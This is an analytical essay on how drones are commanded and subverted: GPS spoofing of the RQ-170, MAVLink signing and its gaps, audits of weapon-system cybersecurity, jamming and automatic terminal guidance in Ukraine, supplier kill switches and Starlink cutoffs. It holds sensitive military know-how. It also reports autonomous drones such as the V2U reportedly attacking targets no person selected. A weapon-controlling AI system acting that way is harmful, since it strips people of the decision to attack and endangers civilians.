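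A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing errors cause large position errors. The civil GPS signal has a published format and, in 2011, had no authentication, so a transmitter could imitate it. The military signal is encrypted, and forging it from scratch requires a key, but an enemy can still jam it or replay genuine signals after a delay. The engineer's account would be easier to believe if the drone's receiver switched to the civil signal when it lost the military one, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

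The drone would also have needed to ignore its other instruments. Military aircraft usually carry an inertial system, which estimates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and needs no outside signal. A good one drifts by a kilometre or two per hour. If the RQ-170 landed near Kashmar thinking it was in Afghanistan, its satellite position was wrong by at least 225 km. To build up that error without exceeding a drift of 2 km per hour, the forgers would have needed

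225 km ÷ 2 km per hour ≈ 112 hours

which is far longer than the flight. So either the computer did not compare the two positions or it trusted the satellites over its own sensors. Designers do sometimes make that choice, because satellite navigation is normally much the more accurate of the two.

The malfunction account is also hard to accept in full, because large drones usually fly home when they lose their link. The fault would have had to disable that behaviour too, yet leave the aircraft able to come down without breaking up. The aircraft's condition is the best evidence for Iran's account, but it doesn't prove a controlled landing. Iran displayed the drone with its underside covered, and the engineer admitted that the underside was damaged. A tailless aircraft of that shape might also sink fairly gently without power.

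A malfunction is the more likely explanation, mainly because a full hijacking would have required Iran to find a stealth aircraft, cut its link and deceive its navigation in one flight. Jamming could also have caused a fault in the autopilot. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) concluded that the description of the hack did not solve the mystery. It remains unsolved because the United States has published no flight data and the aircraft stayed in Iran.

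A drone that flies home when it loses its command link must rely on its navigation to get there. If an enemy can corrupt that navigation, the fail-safe may deliver the aircraft to them. This is a problem for designers whether or not Iran captured the RQ-170 this way.

### The Texas demonstration

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested part of the idea at White Sands in New Mexico, for an audience from the Department of Homeland Security. Their target was a small university-owned helicopter drone hovering several hundred metres from their transmitter. The false signals made the drone calculate that it was climbing, so it descended, and a safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground.

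The team sent no false command, and the link to the safety pilot worked throughout. The demonstration showed that an outsider can move a drone by feeding its navigation system false information, even when every command the drone receives is genuine.

The helicopter test was weak evidence about the RQ-170. The helicopter used the civil GPS signal, and it was close by, nearly stationary and in a known position. A forger needs to know the target's position fairly exactly for the false signals to take over smoothly, and finding that out for a stealth aircraft at high altitude would be much harder. The team also did not land the helicopter at a place of their choosing. In 2013 they steered a large yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm, but their transmitter was on board and the owner had agreed.

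### How a drone checks an order

The command links of military drones are secret, but MAVLink, a message format for small drones, has a published method of authentication. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how version 2 adds 13 bytes to each message:

- a link number of 8 bits, which identifies the channel that carried the message
- a timestamp of 48 bits, counted in steps of ten microseconds since the start of 2015
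- a signature of 48 bits

The drone and its ground station share a 32-byte secret key. To sign a message, the ground station joins the key, the message, the link number and the timestamp, then runs them through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into 256 bits that change unpredictably if any of the input changes. The first 48 bits are the signature. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result doesn't match the signature.

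The timestamp prevents replay attacks because the drone rejects any message older than the last one it accepted on that link. It also rejects any message more than a minute behind its own clock. The drone regularly saves the latest timestamp so that restarting does not make old orders valid again. The 48-bit timestamp counter will last about 89 years.

The link number matters when a drone uses two channels at once. An order sent over a slow radio might arrive after a later one sent over Wi-Fi, and a drone with a single count would reject the earlier order as old. The drone therefore keeps a separate count for each link.

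An enemy without the key could send a signature at random and hope. The chance that one such guess succeeds is

1 ÷ 2⁴⁸ = 1 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656

or about 1 in 280 trillion. An enemy who sent a thousand guesses a second for an hour would still have a chance of only about 1 in 78 million. As with the codes of nuclear weapons, this short number is adequate because every guess has to go through the device. A key made from a simple password would be weaker, because someone who had recorded a signed message could test likely passwords on their own computer.

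MAVLink's signing method proves that the sender had the key, but not which key holder sent the message, because anyone who can check a signature can also make one. This isn't true of the public-key signatures that Bellovin connects with nuclear orders. MAVLink's method also doesn't encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can read every signed order.

Drones can also accept unsigned messages under rules that their makers choose. For example, MAVLink's documentation suggests allowing them over a USB cable, and unsigned reports on radio conditions are always accepted. A ground station may also display the position in a wrongly signed message, with a clear warning, to help find a lost drone whose key has become corrupted. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, leaves signing off by default and accepts all messages until someone turns signing on and installs a key, according to PX4's *MAVLink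 Message Signing*. A drone may therefore accept unauthenticated messages even though its message format supports authentication.

### What signing leaves open

Signing orders does not protect them from jamming, which has become a routine part of drone warfare in Ukraine. Signing would not have helped the Texas helicopter either. In some drones, signing itself depends on navigation signals, because under MAVLink a drone without its own clock is supposed to get the time from GPS.

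A captured drone may have its signing key in memory, and an enemy who extracts the key can forge commands that any drone using it will accept. If a fleet of 500 drones shares one key, losing one drone exposes the other 499. Each of those must then be brought in to load a new key, because MAVLink allows this only over a secure connection such as a cable. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing*, part of the documentation for another open-source autopilot, warns that the key is sent to the drone unencrypted. At five minutes per drone, the work would take nearly 42 hours. Giving every drone its own key limits the exposure to the captured drone, but each ground station then needs 500 keys, which makes it a much more valuable target for theft.

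An intruder who controls the ground station doesn't need to steal the key, because the station will sign his orders. A supplier who can change the station's software could do much the same. In either case the signature would be valid, so the drone would carry out the orders.

### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that intruders can reach the operator's end of American weapon systems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which military teams attacked weapons under development. Nearly all the major programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have kept the weapons from carrying out their missions.

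One two-person test team got into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, so it could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system. In one case an ordinary user could read an administrator's password because the system's internal messages were unencrypted. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. The defenders often didn't notice the attacks. When one team made a system restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

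GAO named no weapons, so its report can't be used to compare drones with ships or missiles. It also warned that programmes might fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests were short and left out some kinds of attack, so they probably missed other flaws. One test official said the most quoted detail, a password guessed in nine seconds, means little because a determined enemy could spend months on it.

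The causes resembled those behind the Predator's open video. Until about 2014 the Pentagon seldom made cybersecurity a requirement for a new weapon, and adding it later costs more. Security updates were also slow. One programme was supposed to install them within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. In a follow-up, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more but had awarded some of the contracts GAO reviewed without any cybersecurity requirements.

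GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that fewer major programmes completed cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster route meant to produce results within five years, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments in time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The fall in the share means little with so few programmes, but about four in five are still testing late or not at all. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's radar, for example, plans two important tests after production begins, when flaws are harder to fix.

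These figures measure whether programmes tested on time, not how many flaws remain, so they don't establish whether American weapons are more secure than in 2018. GAO also judged the programmes against 2020 guidance that the Pentagon has since replaced.

Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device, including those already inside its network. The principle applies directly to the compromised ground station, because its orders come from inside the network. More programmes reported applying zero trust than the year before. In 2025 the Pentagon issued zero-trust guidance for the equipment that supports weapon systems and said that guidance for the weapons themselves would follow.

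## Jamming and automatic targeting in Ukraine's drone war

Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot even if the drone checks the signature on every order. Russian and Ukrainian forces have jammed each other's drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Engineers on both sides have responded by making the radio link harder to jam, replacing it with a cable, or writing software that can finish an attack without it. The method they choose determines how long a person can call off the attack.

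| Method | What a person decides | When the decision becomes irrevocable |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control, with or without relays | The target, and the steering all the way in | At impact; if jamming cuts the link earlier, the drone usually misses |
| Fibre-optic cable | The same | At impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Software that steers to a target the pilot has marked | Which object to attack | When the link fails after the pilot marks the target, or at impact |
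| Target fixed before launch | The place or object, chosen from intelligence | At launch, if the drone has no link |
| Drone that selects its own targets | The area, and the kinds of object to look for | At launch, if the drone has no link |

### Radio control and the jammers

The typical weapon of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives. A pilot watches video from its camera and flies it into the target. The pilot picks the target and can turn the drone away until the last moment. If the link between pilot and drone fails, most such drones fall or drift off course, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande.

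By the spring of 2023 the Russian army had about one major jamming system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind the line, according to *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Ukrainian forces believed that every Russian infantry platoon also had at least one smaller system, usually with directional jammers and equipment for hijacking drones.

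Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. They wrote that Russian interference with satellite navigation contributed to these losses, but they didn't say how many drones jamming brought down. The estimate is also out of date as a measure of scale, since Ukraine was using hundreds of thousands of drones a month by mid-2026, according to CSIS.

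Russian units listened to radio links as well as jamming them. Ukrainian officers told Watling and Reynolds that a Russian headquarters had once warned its troops of an artillery strike after Ukrainian soldiers requested it over radios with 256-bit encryption. The Russians appeared able to decrypt the traffic almost immediately. They could have done so without breaking the cipher if they had captured a radio with a valid key.

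### Changing frequencies and relaying the signal

The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers shortened its range and cut its communications. This account comes from Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Another American drone, the V-BAT, hopped between frequencies and used more powerful links. In a demonstration that its maker organised, it kept working against seven strong jammers at once.

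Ukrainian crews also use relay drones, which pass on the signal from closer to the target and can carry it over hills. The pilot still makes the same decisions when crews use relays or change frequencies.

They help least near the target. Soldiers place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, with a reach of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Suppose a relay hovers 5 km from an attacking drone, and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it. The jammer's signal then arrives

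(5,000 ÷ 250)² = 400 times stronger

Even if the link hops unpredictably among 100 channels and the jammer has to spread its power across all of them, the jammer's signal is four times stronger than the link's in each channel. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the video feed in the last few seconds of flight, when a small steering error makes the drone miss.

### Steering by cable

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands as light, so radio jamming has no effect on them. The pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away at any point before impact, so this answer to jamming preserves the most human control.

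The cable limits the drone's range and adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives. A 50 km spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300, the Kyiv Independent reports, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. Russia has invested heavily in fibre-optic drones and Ukraine relies on them far less, but both import most of their cable from China.

A cable also lets a drone wait for its target. In early 2026, Ukrainian military sources described Russian "sleeper" drones that lie on the ground beside supply routes until something approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. They work much like mines, except that an operator at the other end of the cable can look at the target before attacking it.

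The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV drones have hit plainly civilian targets so often that the practice has become known as "human safari". A better link would not have prevented those attacks, because the pilots could already see whom they were hitting.

### Software that finishes the attack

Terminal guidance is software on the drone that steers it through the last stretch of an attack. One of the most widely used Ukrainian systems is VGI-9, and Bondar's 2025 CSIS study describes how it works:

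1. Before the mission, the crew enter a PIN to enable the targeting function.
2. The pilot flies the drone by radio, while the screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise.
3. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot switches on a cruise control, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.
4. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it.
5. The software steers the drone into the target. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works, and the attack continues if it doesn't.

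The PIN resembles a nuclear code lock, but it is practical for a weapon that troops use every day because the code stays with the crew when the drone leaves. A Russian soldier who recovers the drone cannot use its targeting function without the code, though the PIN does not restrain the crew.

How long a pilot can call off an attack after locking on depends on the jammer's range. Ukrainian target-recognition software can now lock on from about 1 km away in combat, a distance that a drone flying at 100 km per hour would cover in 36 seconds. If a jammer protects only the last 300 metres, the drone would be out of contact for about 11 seconds, leaving the pilot about 25 seconds to notice a mistake. Bondar writes that Ukrainian practice lets operators override the automatic functions, but if a more powerful jammer cuts the link at the moment of lock-on, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

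The scene has more time to change during a longer automatic approach. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can operate by itself from up to 3 km away. At the same speed, flying that distance would take 108 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 150 metres towards the target.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap aircraft made largely of foam and plywood, also continues an attack after losing its link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which Bondar published in April 2026, explains that the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background without identifying it. The software could jump from the truck the pilot marked to another vehicle passing in front of it, and the drone would then attack something nobody had selected. American policy requires semi-autonomous weapons to avoid this when they lose contact.

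It is less clear how much the more expensive Russian Lancet does by itself. One operator said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a reportedly successful Lancet attack on fast sea drones told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

### Hit rates and costs

Bondar's 2025 CSIS study reports that automatic guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates rather than test results, and some interviewees sell the systems.

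The study calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which holds only if the starting success rate is near 20%. From 10%, it would be seven- or eightfold. The improvement is smaller for the best pilots, who succeed 30–50% of the time without help. The two rates may also measure different things, since the higher one may include only drones that got close enough to lock on and leave out those that jamming stopped on the way.

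Even a much smaller gain would make the software worth buying. Ignoring the costs of the crew and the explosives,

cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ share that hit

A $350 radio-controlled drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $2,300 per hit. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its guidance module costs $50 to $100. With a $100 module, the cost per hit falls to $600 at a 75% hit rate, or $1,500 at 30%. A drone with a new 50 km cable costs at least $2,850 even if it never misses, though shorter cables cost less. An army choosing on price would tend to pick the module, although the cable leaves the pilot in control for longer.

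Ukraine began by buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly 2 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. This was her reading of its ambitions, not an official target or a count of deliveries. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone had basic AI functions by April 2026, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

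The software has also spread to drones with longer ranges. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) says Ukraine uses strike drones, such as the American-developed Hornet, that fly 30 to 200 km and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones in this range class in May 2026. The count doesn't include drones that missed.

### Targets fixed before launch

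Ukrainian drones that attack refineries and airfields deep inside Russia must first cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Planners give each drone a route, often with more than 1,000 waypoints, to avoid air defences. Some of these drones navigate by comparing camera footage with stored satellite images, so they need neither satellite navigation nor a pilot to reach the target.

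People can make this kind of decision very carefully. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target and the mission minute by minute. If the drone has no link, no one can change the decision after launch. At 200 km per hour, a drone takes more than six hours to reach a target 1,250 km away. A parked convoy could leave in that time, although a refinery would still be there.

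Operators steer the Lyutyi by hand for most of its final approach, so it is only a partial example of automatic targeting. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how they keep contact with it at long range.

Drones that avoid jamming can still fail to hit their targets. Russian air defences are the main reason that only about 10% of long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI estimate reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

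### Drones that may choose for themselves

The strongest evidence that a weapon in this war selects its own targets concerns the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who had inspected recovered V2Us, said Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Even 50 a day would be about 18,000 a year, equal to less than 1% of the roughly two million FPVs that Russia produced in 2025.

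Bondar's 2026 CSIS report concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage. V2Us from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They also carried a powerful Nvidia computer and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a publicly available program that finds and labels objects in images.

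The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could recall these later drones, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a drone without a radio might also fly to fixed coordinates or search for one particular building. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drones chose their targets, although labeling an object as a truck doesn't establish whose truck it is or who is inside.

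CSIS also cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked together. This is the most alarming report about the V2U, but it dates from before investigators found the versions without modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones. CSIS says the drones coordinate by recognising markings painted on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

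Bondar and Mande's later CSIS paper appears to contradict itself on the V2U. It argues that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but later refers to Russia "fielding fully autonomous systems". The first claim is about a weapon that can take a goal and work out everything else itself. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is less demanding, and the V2U meets it if CSIS's account is right.

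There is less evidence that Ukrainian weapons choose their own targets in combat. In March 2025, Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported Bondar's view that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. Bondar's study from the same month says ZIR can accept a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication, but that doesn't prove troops have used this feature. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* points out that people often call machines autonomous when they only follow pre-programmed steps, so claims about autonomy in this war also need care. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised cooperating swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that anyone has fielded them.

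### The Army of Robots

On 26 September in Lviv, Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelenskyy dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026, announced a private initiative called the Army of Robots. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within twelve, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. He also wants the robots to carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded and clear mines.

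Fedorov is aiming for a price of $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and says Ukraine needs tens of thousands of them, Mukhina reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (2026). Even 20,000 robots would cost $200 million to $400 million. Alex Karp, the head of the American software company Palantir, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's related investment fund, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026).

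The initiative has not publicly settled how much control people would keep. Its website calls for "full autonomy", but the narrator of its launch video says people control the systems from a safe distance, as NDTV reports in *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026). The video is AI-generated, and Livingstone notes in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026) that the work it shows is too complicated for Ukraine's current robots.

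Ukrainian forces carried out an assault without infantry near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. They used dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones to destroy Russian positions. Soldiers still have to occupy the ground after such an attack.

According to official figures, Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, and about 112,000 between January and early September. Fedorov also says that drones account for more than 95% of strikes, whereas CSIS put their share of strike missions on both sides at roughly 80%. None of these numbers measures how many machines choose their own targets. So far, the Army of Robots has only stated an ambition in that area and asked for engineers.

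### Whether jamming makes full autonomy unavoidable

Jamming does not force armies to build drones that choose their own targets, because a drone can fly without a link and still attack only what a person has chosen. The opposing argument is that an enemy can jam any radio link, and a side whose drones fail under jamming will lose to a side whose drones don't, so armies must build drones that need no link. It then wrongly assumes that such drones have to choose their own targets.

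A fixed target can be chosen before launch. Within cable range, the pilot can control the drone through a cable and never lose the link to jamming. Further away, terminal guidance is enough if the pilot can see the target before the drone enters the jammed area or after it leaves. The argument that jamming makes automatic target selection necessary therefore holds only for moving targets that are beyond cable range and in areas where jamming prevents the pilot from seeing them at all. The V2U's range of 40 to 60 km is close to the length of the longest cables in common use, so distance alone did not force Russia to build it. Weight and price may have mattered more.

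The drone could also abort whenever it loses contact. Suppose terminal guidance hits 75% of the time, and jamming cuts the link during 60% of final approaches. A drone that aborted every time this happened would hit 30% of the time, so the attacker would need two and a half times as many drones. An army could afford that if each drone cost $450. But the enemy would learn to put a jammer beside everything, and if 95% of approaches lost contact, the attacker would need about 27 drones per hit.

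An abort rule is therefore hard to justify when the targets are tanks in an open field, and much more reasonable in a town, where a mistaken attack would do the most harm. The rule also requires a safe place for an armed drone to go. The drone might climb out of the jammed area and request permission again, but a small FPV near the end of its battery may only be able to crash.

The shortage of soldiers is probably a stronger reason for full autonomy than jamming. A single FPV mission typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS, and Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine. Controlling drones by cable solves the problem of jamming, but each drone still needs its own pilot. Software that lets one person approve targets for ten drones would reduce the number of pilots needed but leave less time for each decision. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military's long-term aim in 2025 was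 to automate everything except the decision to attack. Leaving that decision to people will become harder as each person handles more drones, even if nobody jams the link.

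## Weapons that a supplier can switch off

A supplier may already have access to a weapon's command link, which an enemy would have to attack from outside. The company that built the weapon, the government that licensed its export and the firm whose satellites carry its orders may each be able to stop it from working. Two Brazilians, Roberto Gallo and Thiago Carneiro, argued at a seminar in February 2020 that countries that buy weapons abroad tend to misunderstand this danger. Their paper appears in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry.

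A kill switch is any means of shutting down a system on command. It normally protects the owner, for example by letting them erase a stolen phone remotely. Gallo and Carneiro worry about switches that a supplier hides in weapons it sells to other countries. Triggering one takes a single bit of information, so almost any radio channel can carry the signal. The switch can be in one electronic component among thousands, and even the weapon's manufacturer may not know it is there.

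They argue that the same access is more dangerous in an autonomous weapon. Someone who could change what the weapon treats as a target could turn it against its owner's troops, which they call a "switch to kill". In a simpler version, a satellite signal would detonate a missile while it is still in the owner's bunker.

Gallo had a commercial interest in the argument. He ran Kryptus, a cryptography company, and headed the association of Brazil's defence and security industries. The paper calls for Brazil to protect its supply chains and rely more on its own defence industry, which would bring business to the association's members. Some of its evidence is also thin, such as the unnamed "private statistics" it cites for the claim that about half of the Pentagon's suppliers had faced supply-chain tampering by 2015.

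### Exocet missiles and rigged cipher machines

Gallo and Carneiro's oldest example is the Falklands War of 1982, in which Argentina used French Exocet missiles against British ships. They call it a classic case of a supplier denying a customer the use of its weapons, and suggest that in a similar war today kill switches would ground French-built jets. But they concede that Argentina fired the missiles. France had stopped deliveries after only five air-launched Exocets arrived, and Argentine naval aircraft used them to hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield and the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor, both of which sank.

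There is better evidence that France helped Britain in the Falklands War than that France could switch off the Exocet missiles it had sold to Argentina. John Nott, Britain's defence secretary during the war, later said that France supplied technical details of the Exocet, and that British agents used them to disable missiles on the world market that Argentina might have bought. A psychoanalyst who had treated President Mitterrand claimed in 2005 that Mitterrand also gave Britain codes to disable the missiles Argentina already had. This is doubtful, because he dated the handover to within days of the attack on HMS Sheffield on 4 May, yet Exocets still hit Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and another destroyer in June. Argentina's main problem was running out of air-launched missiles, a shortage that a supplier can cause without any hidden device.

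The case of Crypto AG is much better documented. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought this Swiss maker of cipher machines in 1970. The company sold machines to more than a hundred governments, with encryption that looked strong but that the two agencies could break. Argentina was a customer, and the United States passed intelligence from Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. Journalists revealed the full story nine days before the Rio seminar.

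The Crypto AG case shows that a supplier can rig security equipment for decades without losing its customers. But the rigged machines exposed messages, and there is no evidence that the agencies could use them to shut anything down. Gallo and Carneiro treat the case as the same kind of attack as the American interception of equipment in transit, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. A buyer can look for tampering in transit by comparing the delivered hardware with the maker's design, but this comparison won't reveal a flaw that the maker put into the design.

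The closest known case to a switch to kill came after the seminar, in September 2024, when Israel remotely detonated thousands of pagers that it had packed with explosives and sold to Hezbollah through front companies. The operation closely resembled the booby-trapped missile in the paper. However, the pagers did not choose targets, and nobody has publicly documented a supplier retargeting an autonomous weapon.

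### The F-35

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that it could. Switzerland said that nobody could block its jets by interfering with their electronics. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch", according to *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, a page on the website of Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet.

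These denials are probably true, though a buyer has no easy way to check them. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a switch either, and explained how the United States could get much the same result by withdrawing its support:

- **Spare parts.** American companies control most of the supply chain. Many electronic units are sealed, and their owners must send them to designated facilities for repair.
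- **Software.** A network called ALIS, which a successor called ODIN is replacing, manages maintenance and loads data onto the jet before each mission.
- **Mission data.** Files prepared in the United States describe enemy radars and help the jet plot a route that avoids detection. Most foreign owners may not test their own versions outside the continental United States.

Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* argues that this dependence on American support amounts to a kill switch. That is nearly right for a long war but wrong for the first few days. Suppose, for illustration, that without American support 5% of the jets still flying break down each week and stay grounded. The share still flying after *n* weeks would be 0.95ⁿ, or about half after 13 or 14 weeks. The owner would have time to fight, negotiate or strip some jets for parts, and withdrawing support would not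 stop a jet in the middle of an attack.

The United States used its control over supply in 2019, when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only F-35 owner to have negotiated the right to operate outside the ALIS network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

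A supplier might also be able to use mission data files to make a weapon kill, without any hidden component. False information in an F-35's file could mislead the pilot about a threat, but the pilot would still decide whether to fire. In an autonomous weapon, similar data might determine what it attacks, and the false file would carry the supplier's genuine signature.

Suppliers also have a reason not to install a hidden switch, because customers who discovered it might stop buying. Gallo and Carneiro do not weigh this risk against the incentives they list. In March 2025 Canada and Portugal were publicly reconsidering the F-35 because of the political climate, although neither government mentioned a kill switch. Crypto AG's long survival suggests that some suppliers would take the risk anyway.

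### Starlink coverage in 2022

Starlink is a satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine has relied on it since 2022 for military communications and for controlling drones. SpaceX can block a terminal through the network, without needing a hidden part in the drone.

Reuters' July 2025 investigation *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* describes the first reported case of a supplier switching off service over a battlefield. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. They believed he feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. Surveillance drones lost their links and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to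 surround Russian troops in Beryslav failed as a result.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error, and Musk had written in March 2025 that the company would never carry out such a shutdown. The shutdown probably happened, because people inside the company and soldiers at the front described it independently. Its military importance is less certain, because Ukraine retook Beryslav anyway. The shutdown was separate from Musk's refusal, in the same month, to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

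In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that Ukraine's army could use Starlink for communications, but that the company had taken steps to restrict the service's offensive use with drones, according to B1TV's *Firma SpaceX a lui Elon Musk interzice Kievului să folosească tehnologia Starlink*.

### The approved list of 2026

Russian troops also obtained Starlink terminals, despite American sanctions. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that they began using the terminals to guide drones on a large scale in December 2025. Ukrainian jamming of ordinary radio and satellite navigation did not stop these drones. On 26 January 2026, one circled over Kyiv for several hours.

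SpaceX responded with emergency restrictions, and on 1 February Musk said that they had worked. Ukraine began registering terminals the next day. Bereziuk reports in *Ministry of Defense* that soldiers registered through DELTA, a military data system, while civilians and companies had separate procedures. Ukraine compiles the list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocks the rest. Russian terminals began failing in large numbers early on 5 February.

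After Russian forces lost access to Starlink, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister claimed that their command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. But one commander quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* said that assaults had only slowed, and another had noticed no change. The cutoff clearly disrupted Russian communications, but it probably had a modest effect on the ground fighting.

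The list also blocked the terminals of Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered them in time. One officer said the shutdown had left two of her combat positions without communications (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Ukraine at first updated the list only once a day, so a newly registered terminal could stay blocked for hours. A captured terminal could presumably keep working for hours after it was reported lost.

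The list identifies terminals but not the people using them. Thubron (2026) reports in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* that Russian forces soon advertised for Ukrainian civilians willing to register terminals in their own names. Khimich writes that one Russian agent registered more than 1,000. He argues that a network open to large numbers of civilians cannot reliably exclude an enemy, so its operators must restrict civilian access or accept some abuse.

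### The speed limit

SpaceX also made Starlink terminals in Ukraine disconnect when moving faster than about 70 km/h, which made them much less useful on attack drones. Ukrainian forces were exempt through special military accounts, according to a Ukrainian specialist quoted in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). These accounts use Starshield, a military version of Starlink, which is under US government control. Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's contract.

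In October 2026, terminals on the Ukrainian military accounts also began losing their links when moving at high speed. Militarnyi, TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026) report the main events, and Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) adds the latest explanations.

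| Date in 2026 | What Ukrainians reported | What the American side said |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 October | Links failed at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, then only above about 160 | Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits |
| 24 October | Full speed returned | Nobody took responsibility |
| 12 November | Links again failed at 161 km/h, along the front and over occupied territory | SpaceX said that nothing had changed |
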